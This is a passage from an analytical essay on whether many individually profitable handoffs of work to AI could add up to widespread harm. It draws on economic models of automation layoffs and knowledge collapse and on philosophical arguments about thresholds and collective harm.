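Each handoff in the example also has an external cost. It earns the firm that makes it 2 million and costs the other firm 5 million, regardless of which moves first. If it affects nobody else, *L* is 5 million, the marginal effect is a loss of 3 million, and combined profits fall from 20 million to 17 million and then to 14 million. Each handoff is then both a harm to others and a net harm, so the example is an ordinary case of privately rewarded harmful acts and doesn't show that beneficial acts can add up to a loss.

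Handoffs can also benefit the pump manufacturers' customers. If each handoff lowers prices and saves customers $4 million a year, *L* falls to 1, so the handoff still harms others slightly but does good on balance. If the saving is $6 million, *L* is −1. Others then gain overall from each handoff, and the two handoffs leave the world $6 million a year better off, even though both manufacturers wish neither had started. Price competition often works like this, and it is mostly good for the public. So competitive pressure to adopt AI is, on its own, weak evidence that adoption harms anyone other than the competitors.

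People also compare the present with the past, which can give another answer. Suppose cheaper steel adds 4 million to every figure in the table while the firms are adopting AI. Each firm then makes 11 million, up from 10 million, and its managers may well credit the new system, even though each firm would have made 14 million without the two handoffs.

Duvenaud says the short run "probably looks really good for the average human". He expects almost all goods and services to become much cheaper and services to become much better. People might even spend a long period with little power but living in something like luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. In his account, the frightening phase comes later, when land, power or some other basic resource becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it.

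This concession by one of the paper's authors is probably the closest he comes to claiming that each step is beneficial. But he is describing a whole period, in which many handoffs happen alongside everything else that AI makes possible. Ten thousand handoffs could leave people better off than before even if a thousand of them did harm. He is also describing an average, which may mean little for a particular group. His own example is the English aristocracy, who, as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while their civilization became much richer.

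### Which gains rule out slight damage

A handoff can benefit its maker and still be "slightly damaging" on any of the four readings. The same is true if it benefits everyone directly involved, because the loss may fall on strangers, as it did on the people who would have had the buyers' new jobs. Only a gain to everyone, with all effects counted, rules out harm to others. It also rules out net harm, since the maker and the rest of the world both gain.

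A handoff like the ministry's can benefit everyone and still make society's work depend a little less on people, so the benefit does not contradict contribution. A handoff that hurt nobody may still have carried expected harm if it was a bad risk for others when the maker took it, just as driving drunk is a bad risk even when the driver gets home without hitting anyone. A handoff avoids expected harm only if others gain on average across the possible outcomes.

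Harm to others has to be measured against what would have happened if this maker alone had held back, so a rise in living standards since last year doesn't settle whether there was harm. The figures that firms usually publish about AI, such as money saved or hours freed, don't settle it either, because they measure the maker's gain. The ministry's 5,000 fewer wrong decisions are better evidence, since that benefit goes to applicants. But they would show an overall gain only if people who never applied didn't suffer a larger loss.

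## Private gains whose costs are spread over others

Some handoffs fit Bostrom's Type-2b category exactly as he defined it. The delegator gains, others together lose more than it gains, and the loss spreads so widely that the delegator hardly feels its own share. This was already true of the two pump manufacturers, Ash and Birch, where each firm's handoff cost its rival more than the firm itself earned. The problem grows with the number of firms, because each delegator then bears a smaller part of the damage it does.

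Suppose 100 firms sell to the same customers. A firm that hands work to AI gains $5 million a year, but the handoff costs each of the 100 firms, including that one, $0.1 million a year. The firm nets $4.9 million and the other 99 lose $9.9 million between them, so the group loses $5 million. Whatever the others do, each firm is $4.9 million better off if it hands off the work. But if all 100 do so, each gains $5 million and loses $10 million from the combined handoffs, which leaves it $5 million a year worse off than if none had.

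If nobody outside the group gains or loses, these handoffs are "slightly damaging" on every reading of the phrase. They leave others worse off, lower the total, and add to losses that together become large. The expected harm equals the actual harm because every handoff causes a loss of 10. Bostrom's definition fits them without rewording.

A hundred firms is hardly "a great many actors", but the incentive is stronger with more firms. If a million firms share the cost of 10 million dollars per handoff, each loses ten dollars. The firm that makes the handoff still gains 5 million dollars, less its own ten, and no other firm would notice the loss. Once each firm has made one handoff, every firm has lost 10 million dollars to gain 5 million.

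### When the first handoffs do good

The cost of a handoff can rise as more firms make one. The first few firms to dismiss their buyers may do little harm, since ten people can usually find other work, but the hundredth firm's buyers have to look for work in a crowded market. Suppose that the *k*-th handoff costs 0.2*k* in total, which the 100 firms again share equally. The first handoff then costs 0.2, the 25th costs 5 and the 100th costs 20. Each firm still gains 5 from its own handoff before paying its share of the cost.

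| Handoff | Maker nets | Other 99 firms lose | Effect on the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.998 | 0.198 | +4.8 | 4.8 |
| 25th | 4.95 | 4.95 | 0 | 60 |
| 50th | 4.90 | 9.90 | −5 | −5 |
| 100th | 4.80 | 19.80 | −15 | −510 |

Each of the first 24 handoffs raises total welfare, the 25th leaves it unchanged, and each later one lowers it. A single owner of all 100 firms would stop at the 25th, with a total gain of 60. Separate owners continue because each firm, including the last, bears only 0.2 of the 20 in harm that its handoff causes. If all 100 firms hand off, total welfare falls by 510.

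The firms could easily miss the turning point, because their combined profits stay above the starting level until the 49th handoff, when total gains and total losses both reach 245. Between the 25th and the 49th, anyone who compared current profits with the starting level would conclude that AI had made the firms richer, although each new handoff was reducing their combined profits.

When the damage starts depends on whether "harm" means harm to others or net harm. The first handoff already harms the other firms by 0.198, but only the 26th and later handoffs do net harm when they happen. Bostrom's text better supports reading it as harm to others, so the early handoffs probably belong in his category too, even though they do more good than harm.

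The order in which the firms handed off also matters less than it appears from the table. Once all 100 have done so, undoing any one handoff would save 20 and give up 5, so each handoff, including the first, then has a marginal effect of −15. The first maker's handoff did good at the time, but the firms would now be better off without it.

### Dismissed workers are also customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, one firm's handoff of tasks to AI costs the other firms money because people who lose their jobs spend less. The model covers one industry of *N* identical firms over a single period. A firm pays a wage for each task done by a person and a lower price for each task done by AI, and each automated task eliminates one job. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task is more expensive to integrate. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's products, while owners,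 in the basic version, spend nothing on them. New jobs or benefits replace only part of the lost pay.

With the paper's illustrative values and a wage of 100, AI does a task for 30, workers spend half their income in the industry, and dismissed workers recover 30 per cent of the pay they lose. Automating a task saves the firm 70 but costs the industry 35 in sales, because the worker's income falls by 70 and the worker would have spent half of that on the industry's products. Firms share sales equally, so if there are seven of them, the one that automates loses 5 in sales and its six rivals lose 30 between them.

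A firm automates tasks until the cost of fitting AI into the next one equals the gain from automating it. If *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the industry's lost sales per task and *N* is the number of firms, that gain is *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, or 65. Firms that decided together would count the whole loss and stop when the cost reached *s* − *ℓ*, or 35. With the paper's value for the cost of fitting AI in, each of the seven firms automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although all would earn most if each automated 35 per cent. Profits still rise, but by only about 1.6 per cent of the original wage bill instead of 6.1 per cent. Workers' total income falls by 45.5 per cent instead of 24.5 per cent.

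Every firm in the model knows exactly how layoffs reduce sales, but this foresight doesn't help, because its rivals' layoffs cost it the same amount whether or not it automates too. It can only choose whether to take the saving as well. A monopolist would hold back because it would bear all 35 of the lost sales itself. Adding competitors makes the problem worse, although people usually expect competition to restrain firms.

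The 100 firms with a constant cost are a special case of this model, in which integrating AI costs nothing, the saving is 5 and the lost sales are 10. Every firm then automates everything and ends up poorer than if none had. Firms end up poorer only if AI is fairly expensive. Dismissed workers cut their spending by no more than the income they lost, so when AI is cheap enough, the saving exceeds the lost sales. With the spending habits above, that happens once AI costs less than 65 per cent of the wage. If integrating AI still costs nothing, the owners as a group then also want full automation. Each automated task still harms other owners by taking sales from them, but it no longer lowers the owners' total profit.

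*The AI Layoff Trap* compares six remedies by whether they change a firm's gain from automating one more task. In the model, a universal basic income adds the same amount to spending whatever firms do, so it protects people's living standards without slowing automation. It may also attract new firms into the industry, which widens the gap. A profit tax takes the same fraction whatever firms choose, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining, which replaces more of workers' lost income, and giving workers a share of profits both narrow the gap, but neither closes it unless workers' lost spending returns in full. No firm would offer a profit share voluntarily.

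An agreement between some of the firms helps a little. If four of the seven decided together, they would automate 50 per cent of their tasks. But each could earn more by breaking the agreement, and firms cannot easily see how much work their rivals have automated. In the basic model, the only complete remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on rivals, which is 30 in this example. With this tax, firms would choose to automate 35 per cent of their tasks without an agreement. To apply it, a government would need to measure each firm's automation, and firms might move the work abroad.

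If dismissed workers instead find better-paid jobs, their extra spending benefits every firm, and firms automate too little. *The AI Layoff Trap* mentions building data centres and energy infrastructure as a possible source of such jobs, but points out that past layoffs have caused large and lasting losses of earnings. It also presents the trap as a structural vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way. The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, since standard competitive models predict that cost-cutting technology will raise profits.

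### Losses that somebody else gains

Economists have a standard objection to counting such losses. When a product's price falls, the seller loses exactly what the buyer saves. An effect that reaches other people only through prices or wages is called a *pecuniary externality*, and in a textbook competitive market it moves money from one person to another without reducing the total. A second bakery on a street takes customers from the first, but people wouldn't consider opening it slightly harmful to civilization.

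The objection is strong against the basic version of the layoff model. Each firm there produces as much after automating as before, and the price falls until buyers take all of it. Dismissed workers buy fewer goods, and everyone else gets more for the same money. *The AI Layoff Trap* calls the result a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is nobody's gain, but it adds up only the money incomes of owners and workers, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem when it considers AI that produces more per task than a person does. Better AI then widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly, but the paper's measure of welfare understates what consumers gain.

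The same correction can reverse the result in the example of the 100 firms. If the 0.1 that each firm loses is a price cut, customers gain the 10 that the firms lose, much as cheaper pumps could make up for what Ash and Birch lost. Each handoff then adds 5 to total welfare instead of taking 5 away, and everyone else, taken together, also gains slightly.

Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz gave the classic reply in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986). Price effects cancel out only if people are well informed and markets are complete, which roughly means that anyone can insure against any risk and borrow against future income. Real economies do not meet these conditions. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that without them, price changes generally do affect efficiency, and some set of taxes or subsidies could in principle make everyone better off.

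Nobody can buy insurance against AI making their occupation worthless. Suppose a dismissed buyer's former colleagues at other firms now earn 10,000 dollars a year less because more people are competing for their jobs. Their employers gain the 10,000. But a worker with a mortgage and no savings may have to sell the house at a bad moment, or take the first job on offer instead of spending a year retraining, and no employer gains from those losses. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites a related finding by Beraja and Zorzi (2025) that automation is inefficient when displaced workers cannot borrow while they move to new work. This would be true even with a single firm, because it doesn't depend on competition. Idle time is also a real loss. And if people whose work was worth 100 can now find only work worth 30, lower prices do not make up the difference.

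The reply shows that losses passed on through prices can be real, but not that they are large. Suppose each handoff costs the firms 10, of which customers gain 9 and 1 is wasted. The maker nets 4.9 and others lose 0.9 overall, so the handoff harms others slightly but still adds 4 to the total. More than half of the price effect would have to be waste before the handoff became a net harm. Economists would have to estimate the wasted share for each kind of handoff, and it probably varies a lot between a town with one large employer and a city with thousands.

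### Bargaining power

Some of the bargaining power that people lose to AI is of this pecuniary kind. In an extension of the layoff model, dismissed workers compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down. In the model, this slows automation by making it less attractive, but it also cuts the pay of people who kept their jobs, as a result of other firms handing work to AI. In the extreme case, wages fall until people cost little more than the machines, and automation stops only because firms have hardly anything left to save. Still, a welder who can no longer get 5,000 dollars more by threatening to quit has lost money that the employer keeps, so their combined total is the same if nothing else changes.

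But employees can use their power over an employer for more than raising their own pay. A company buyer who refuses to deal with a crooked supplier, or an official who balks at a cruel rule, protects people outside the workplace. Benefits claimants don't pay officials extra for being willing to refuse, and the ministry doesn't budget for it either. When the ministry replaces the officials with AI, claimants lose that protection. No market price reflects that loss, so it is an external cost in the ordinary sense, like exhaust from a car.

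Other workers may lose something too. A general strike puts pressure on a government because so much stops when people stay at home. Each employer who can keep going through a strike makes it a little less effective for everyone else. As in the 100-firm example, the maker gets all of the saving and bears hardly any of the loss.

The external cost may nevertheless be much smaller than the gain. Suppose the ministry's handoff raises the yearly chance that a cruel rule takes effect from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and that such a rule would cost claimants 200 million dollars. The expected loss is 200,000 dollars a year. If a wrong decision costs an applicant 1,000 dollars, the system saves applicants 5 million dollars by avoiding 5,000 wrong decisions. Claimants as a group are then far better off with the system, even after subtracting the expected loss. The chance of a cruel rule would have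 to rise by 2.5 percentage points for the loss to equal the gain. Nobody has good estimates of such probabilities, and the result might also change once most other ministries have replaced their officials.

Lost influence also harms people later than lost sales do, if at all. In the layoff model, rivals lose revenue as soon as the dismissed workers stop spending. Claimants lose nothing until a government tries something that officials would have resisted. The government may also want the freedom to act without that resistance, and gain from it. If it taxes people more and spends the money well, much of their loss is a transfer, but if it persecutes them, they lose far more than it gains. The harm to others therefore depends on what the state later does, whereas the lost sales follow directly from the handoffs.

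### Knowledge that people share for free

Much of what people learn is useful to others who never pay for it. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model (*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, 2026), AI advice weakens the incentive to learn and so reduces the knowledge people can share. In their example, a software engineer tracks down a rare bug, and the engineer's main reward is a working system. A clear public explanation of the bug would help many future developers but bring the engineer very little.

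In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor needs to understand how a disease works and also what is wrong with this patient, and the second is of little use without the first. People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort, but their reward comes from knowing their own case. Their effort also adds to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI advice supplies knowledge of the particular case directly, so people make less effort and add less to general knowledge.

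The model measures general knowledge by its precision *X*, which is high when people's shared picture of the world is close to the truth. Each generation adds an amount *E* by learning, and changes in the world make some of the old knowledge obsolete. If Σ² measures how fast the world changes, the next generation inherits a precision given by

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *E*) + Σ²

With Σ² at 0.1, a generation that inherits 5 and adds 5 passes on 5, so the stock of general knowledge holds steady. If AI advice leads people to add only 3, the next generation inherits about 4.4, and the stock would settle near 4.2 if learning stayed at 3. But the stock falls further, because general knowledge makes knowledge of a particular case worth having. As general knowledge declines, people have less reason to learn, so they add even less.

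In the model, the outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists express as an elasticity. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI advice reduces the stock of general knowledge, but a society that starts with any knowledge settles at a stable level above zero. If it is above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge slides towards none at all, and once AI advice passes a certain accuracy, every society does.

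Under a further technical condition, welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to some level and then falls, much as the first 25 handoffs helped the 100 firms and the rest hurt them. Each person is still right to use the advice, because more accurate advice can only help them given the knowledge they have inherited, and their own effect on the common stock of knowledge is too small to notice. The losers are later generations, whereas in the layoff model they are rivals in the same market. The objection about prices does not apply here, because no one else gains the knowledge that people fail to discover or write down.

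The remedy differs too. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who deliberately makes AI advice less accurate. The regulator caps accuracy at the best long-run level, but if general knowledge has fallen too low, first suppresses the advice completely until that knowledge recovers. That policy would be hard to explain to a patient who wants the best available advice. They also find that better ways of pooling what people have learned raise welfare at any level of AI accuracy, which seems a far easier place to start.

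The model's worst outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody has tested well. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes five criticisms of the model, including that its crucial elasticity is unmeasured and that it assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. The criticism about general knowledge applies mainly to the basic version. In an extension, AI generates some general knowledge, as it can in games or formal proofs where a machine can check the answer. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and do not overlap, and argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change its main results about stability. That seems a serious omission in a theory about how societies keep knowledge, but older people who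 had relied on AI themselves might not have much to pass on.

Some evidence supports the first step, in which people share less once AI can help them. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and Acemoglu and colleagues report a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics that ChatGPT covers well. But many questions on sites like Stack Overflow repeat old ones, and if AI now answers those, posts could fall by a quarter with little loss of new knowledge. It would be more worrying if the hard questions disappeared.

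### Science and short stories

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides large-scale evidence of individual gains alongside a narrowing of science as a whole. The study analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and checked its results against experts' labels. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

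Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Early-career scientists who used AI were expected to lead a research project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't. As a group, though, scientists who used AI covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far samples of papers spread out. The AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less than the others, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another. AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful, which may draw scientists away from questions with little data.

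These figures fit the pattern of private gain and shared loss, but they do not prove that AI caused either. More ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues found that the advantages persisted when they compared scientists at similar early stages of their careers, but they say they cannot fully identify cause and effect. Some of the individual gain may also come at other scientists' expense, since people have limited time to read and cite papers.

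The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science as it is with science as it would have been without AI. A narrow group of papers can still add to what science covers if nobody would otherwise have written them. Most of the methods in the data are also older statistical tools that scientists use for particular analyses, so the study is better evidence about following the data than about letting a machine decide what to investigate. Hao and colleagues also accept that overlapping work may have benefits, because it helps scientists check each other's results and find solid answers to central questions.

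They also found that teams that used AI had on average 1.99 junior scientists instead of 2.89, while the number of established scientists fell much less, from 4.01 to 3.58. Each team may have lost nothing by this, but junior scientists learn by working in teams, and other teams later hire them. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which firms that automate entry-level work disrupt the transfer of practical knowledge from experts to novices, which lowers long-run growth. If research works the same way, a team that does without a junior member saves a salary now and leaves other teams with fewer experienced people to hire later.

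An older experiment found a similar pattern in fiction, and it gives better evidence of cause because the researchers assigned AI help at random. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. About 600 other people judged the stories. Those by writers with access to five ideas scored about 8 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness (roughly, how suitable they were for publication). But stories written with AI ideas resembled each other more than stories by people who worked alone.

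The harm from lost variety is more like the rising kind than the constant kind. Someone who reads one AI-assisted story probably gets a slightly better story. Someone who reads a hundred may find them rather alike, and each additional story adds to the sameness, though its writer still gets the higher score.

### How far this is from devastation

None of these studies found harm close to the decade-long halving of world output that Bostrom counts as devastation. Science can continue with AI papers that cover a 4.63 per cent narrower range, and readers can cope with a run of similar stories.

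The layoff model is further from his measure than its name suggests. In the example with seven firms, workers lose 45.5 per cent of their income, which would be a social catastrophe if it happened across an economy, but the firms' output does not fall. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. Even so, governments have ways to support spending, including a universal basic income, which would not require slowing automation.

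In a complete knowledge collapse, general knowledge vanishes, and in the basic model even excellent advice about particular cases is then useless. A society in that condition could hardly keep its hospitals or power stations running. But a complete collapse requires that AI discover nothing of general use, and that either people give up learning very readily or AI advice become almost perfectly accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the collapse is possible under their assumptions, but do not estimate how likely it is.

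Nobody has a comparable model or measurement of lost bargaining power. The harm depends mostly on what firms and states do once they no longer need people. Output might even rise while people lose their influence, so a measure of devastation based on output could miss the loss entirely.

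## Whether steps that each do net good can add up to disaster

In the models of layoffs and shared knowledge, each handoff does other people some harm, which explains why many handoffs add up to a loss. The ministry's benefits system is harder to explain because it seems to leave the world better off on balance, yet it belongs to a process that could end very badly. Whether good steps can lead to a bad end depends on what we compare each step with.

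### The accounting argument

Let *W*(0) be total welfare before anyone hands anything off, *W*(1) total welfare after the first handoff, and so on up to *W*(*n*). The change that comes with the *k*-th handoff is *W*(*k*) − *W*(*k* − 1). The accounting argument has three premises:

1. The total change, *W*(*n*) − *W*(0), equals the sum of the changes that come with the handoffs, taken in order.
2. The end is far worse than the start, so the total change is negative.
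3. A sum can be negative only if at least one of the numbers in it is negative.

So at least one handoff lowered total welfare when it happened. The average change is also negative, because it is the total change divided by *n*. If welfare goes from 100 to 103, then to 105 and then to 60, the changes are +3, +2 and −45, which add up to −40. The levels in between cancel out, so the changes add up to the total change however strongly the handoffs affect one another.

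The philosopher Allan Gibbard made this argument in 1971 about people who cheat when a gas supply is under strain. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes his conclusion that if the combined effect of the cheating is disastrous, at least one person's cheating must have done net harm.

The same reasoning settles part of the puzzle about ten million handoffs worth $100 each. If each handoff adds $100 when it happens, the world ends up a billion dollars richer, however the handoffs interact. But the $100 could instead be what each handoff would add if it were the only one. Suppose either of two officials in a ministry could block a cruel rule, and replacing either one saves $100. If both are replaced, nobody can block the rule, and it costs claimants $1,000. Either replacement alone gains $100, but whichever comes second loses $900, so the two together lose $800.

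A second version of the argument doesn't require adding up different people's welfare, a practice many economists distrust. If every handoff leaves every person at least as well off as before it, nobody can be worse off at the end than at the start. So if people end up powerless and worse off for it, at least one step must have made each of them worse off. This version is very secure, but it rules out little, since hardly any real handoff leaves everyone at least as well off. Even the ministry's system gets some cases wrong that an official would have got right.

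Both versions depend on four conditions:

- The figures include every effect, so a loss that arrives in thirty years belongs to the handoff that caused it.
- One standard of value applies from start to finish, even if people's own values change on the way.
- The ranking is consistent. If the world is at least as good after the second handoff as after the first, and at least as good after the first as before it, then it is at least as good after both as before either.
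- Each comparison is with the situation just before the handoff, in the order in which the handoffs happen.

People who say that every handoff does good may have left out some effects. If ten million handoffs each appear to be worth 100 dollars but also cause an unrecorded loss of 300 dollars, the world loses a net two billion dollars. That would be an ordinary Type-2b vulnerability, in which the slightly damaging acts look beneficial. The condition about order is more interesting, because people can violate it even when they count every effect.

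### A loss at the 60th handoff

A *threshold* is the smallest number of acts that causes a large harm. Suppose 100 makers each gain 1 from a handoff, and the handoffs have no other effect until the 60th, when society loses 1,000, perhaps because a general strike can no longer stop anything essential.

| Handoff | Change in total welfare | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | +1 | 1 |
| 59th | +1 | 59 |
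| 60th | −999 | −940 |
| 61st | +1 | −939 |
| 100th | +1 | −900 |

Ninety-nine handoffs each add 1 and the other subtracts 999, so the total change is −900, an average of −9 per handoff. The accounting argument is right that some step did harm.

Now suppose all 100 makers have gone ahead. If any one of them alone had held back, the other 99 handoffs would still have caused the loss, and the world would have missed a gain of 1. This is true even of the maker that went 60th, because the next handoff would have taken its place. Each of the 100 handoffs is therefore a net good, given what the others do. To prevent the loss, at least 41 makers, no matter which, would have had to hold back together.

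This is *overdetermination*, in which more acts occur than the harm needs, so removing any one of them would not prevent it. The 100 marginal effects, each measured with the other 99 handoffs in place, add up to +100, while the total change is −900. These figures are consistent because effects have to add up to the total only when they are measured in order, each with just the earlier handoffs in place. Handoffs can therefore lead to disaster even if each does net good given what everyone else does, but not if each does net good when added to the earlier ones. The accounting argument proves that some step was harmful, but not that any one maker would have helped by holding back.

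Kagan illustrates the same structure with chickens. A butcher orders another crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. If 67 people buy a chicken that day, he orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one customer, including the 50th, had stayed at home. If exactly 50 people buy one, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying at home. Whether a customer's purchase makes a difference therefore depends on how many other people buy chickens, not on the customer's place in the queue.

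If exactly 60 makers hand off, each of them could have saved society 1,000 by holding back, so each handoff has a marginal effect of −999. These effects add up to a loss of 59,940, but the actual loss is 940. Marginal effects can greatly overstate a joint harm as well as hide it. The average doesn't describe the individual handoffs either, since none of them changes welfare by −9. Kagan makes a related point about a rescue in which five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Dividing the total gives each person credit for five lives, although all 25 would still have been saved if any one of the five had left.

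The example also assumes that the loss is the same size whenever it strikes. If the loss is permanent, making one handoff fewer might postpone it. Suppose firms and states make ten million handoffs in the 20 years before a threshold, about one a minute, and that crossing it permanently halves a world output of 100 trillion dollars a year. One handoff fewer would then delay the loss by a minute, saving about 95 million dollars of output. On these figures, each handoff before the threshold does enormous harm to others. But the calculation assumes that nobody else would make the handoff instead and that a difference of one handoff in ten million would change when the loss occurs, which is hard to believe. It also doesn't apply to a disaster of fixed length, since postponing such a disaster would not shorten it.

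### Which kinds of slight damage remain

If the loss has a fixed size and all 100 handoffs have been made, no single handoff harms others or does net harm. Each still contributes to the disaster, because it adds one to the number of handoffs on which the disaster depends. Katz defends a similar distinction for shoppers, arguing that a single purchase can contribute causally to a massively overdetermined harm without making any difference to it. Katz admits that this does not settle how much such a small contribution matters.

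Derek Parfit gave a simple case of overdetermination in the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, but together they kill him. Parfit argued that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts and ignore what a set of acts does together.

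Bostrom's definition already does half of this, since it describes the "combined effect" of the actions as devastation. On a smaller scale, the set of 100 handoffs easily passes the same kind of test. But the set can be harmful without each handoff being slightly damaging. Bostrom's definition fits the threshold example if he counts contributing to a combined harm as damaging, but not if an act is damaging only when it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.

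That leaves expected harm, which depends on what the maker believes about the others. In the example, a handoff causes the loss only if exactly 59 other makers hand off. It gains 1 for certain and risks a loss of 1,000, so it does net harm in expectation if the maker puts the chance of that loss at more than one in a thousand.

### What a maker can expect

Kagan argues that people in this position should usually expect harm. If *n* people act, they produce a total good of *g* and a total bad of *B*, and one act triggers all the bad. He gives each act a 1 in *n* chance of being the trigger, so its expected effect is (*g* − *B*)/*n*. With a total good of 100 and a total bad of 1,000 spread over 100 handoffs, that is −9, the same as the average effect per handoff.

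Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* proves that the two figures agree when every possible number of other handoffs is equally likely. Suppose a maker thinks that the number of others who will hand off is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The total is then equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100 if the maker hands off too, and anything from 0 to 99 if it doesn't. Totals from 1 to 99 have the same chance either way, so they cancel. The only difference is a 1 per cent chance of ending up with 100 handoffs instead of none, so the expected effect of handing off is 1 per cent of −900, or −9. The proof works wherever the threshold lies, and for any number of thresholds.

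However, people seldom know so little. Budolfson imagines Richard, who prints paper T-shirts and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them a month. He prints 20,000 each month and sells the surplus cheaply to a neighbour, who burns it. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. For one purchase to lead to one extra shirt on average, there would need to be about a 1 in 5,000 chance that monthly sales came to exactly 18,001. Anyone who knows Richard's sales knows that the chance is far smaller, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is practically zero.

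Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers. Wholesalers can sell old meat to a dog-food plant, and ranchers may raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, regardless of price. A buffer lowers the chance that one purchase has an effect, but he denies that the possible effect always grows enough to compensate. The most important factor is how far the expected number of purchases is from the number that would trigger a change.

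Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them. Even a shopper who knows there is a buffer can't be sure of being far from a threshold without knowing roughly where it is and how many other people will buy. Hedden doubts that even industry experts know this for chickens. He adds that small losses can have large effects later, for example by persuading someone not to go into ranching. He thinks close elections are easier to judge because voters have polls and know how many votes it takes to win.

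Both seem right, but about different cases. Suppose the maker in the threshold example thinks each of the other 99 has a 60 per cent chance of handing off, independently of the rest. The chance that exactly 59 others hand off is then about 8 per cent, and the handoff has an expected effect of about −80. If the maker instead thinks the chance is 90 per cent each, it expects about 89 of them to hand off. Exactly 59 is then almost impossible, and the expected effect is very close to +1.

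Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to push nearly everyone into adopting AI. A firm that believes them will expect handoffs to go well past any threshold even without its own, and can conclude that its own handoff does no expected harm. But if it thinks adoption could still go either way, it should expect its handoff to do a lot of harm. So the more confident firms are that the disaster is coming, the less each may expect to add to it. This fits badly with Bostrom's category of "vulnerability", which he reserves for situations where devastation is extremely likely by default.

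Uncertainty about the threshold could restore the expected harm. Suppose a maker knows that all 100 will hand off but thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from the first to the 100th. There is then a 1 per cent chance that it is exactly 100, in which case holding back would prevent the loss, so the handoff's expected effect is again −9. But if the maker is sure that the threshold lies between 20 and 80, the expected harm disappears. Nobody knows where a threshold for human influence might be, so Hedden's side of the dispute is more persuasive for early handoffs, when the threshold might still be ahead, than for late ones.

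### Steps too small to notice

Some philosophers deny that there has to be a threshold. In Parfit's case of the thousand dials, known as the harmless torturers, the victim ends up in agony although no single turn makes a noticeable difference. *What Is the Point of Helping?* describes a case from the same chapter in which the small acts help people. Ten thousand people lie wounded and thirsty in a desert, and 10,000 others each pour a pint of water into a cart that will share it equally among them. One pint gives each wounded person a ten-thousandth of a pint more, which nobody could notice, but all the pints together relieve everybody's thirst.

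If no single turn of a dial makes the pain worse, an outcome could become terrible without any harmful step, and the accounting argument would be wrong. Kagan argues that this is impossible. When asked about pain, the victim answers "no" with no current and "yes" with the full current. If every state felt exactly like the one before it, the answer could never change. He concludes that at least one turn of a dial makes a difference the victim can feel, even if the victim might miss it when comparing only two neighbouring states. The difference might be as slight as reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10.

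Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). According to Hedden, one of her objections was that people's reports of what they feel may be inaccurate, so a different answer need not mean a different pain. She also accused Kagan of dismissing the sorites paradox, the puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap. In her example, two poor communities have an equal claim to clean water. Giving one of them a few more drops wouldn't make the division any less fair, but giving it enough drops would.

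In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) also finds two variants of Kagan's argument problematic. One assumes that a person who cannot perceive a difference between A and B, or between B and C, cannot perceive one between A and C. The other assumes that a person can always detect a difference between two neighbouring states by comparing both with a third.

Hedden accepts much of this criticism but thinks Kagan's conclusion can be defended more simply. If A is exactly as painful as B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. Agony is not exactly as painful as no pain, so somewhere in the series two neighbouring states must differ in how painful they are, though the victim may be unable to tell which two. Some animals can probably feel more and less pain without being able to compare their pains, and it would be strange to conclude that the differences don't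 matter to them. The same reasoning applies to the water, because "exactly as fair as" works like "exactly as painful as".

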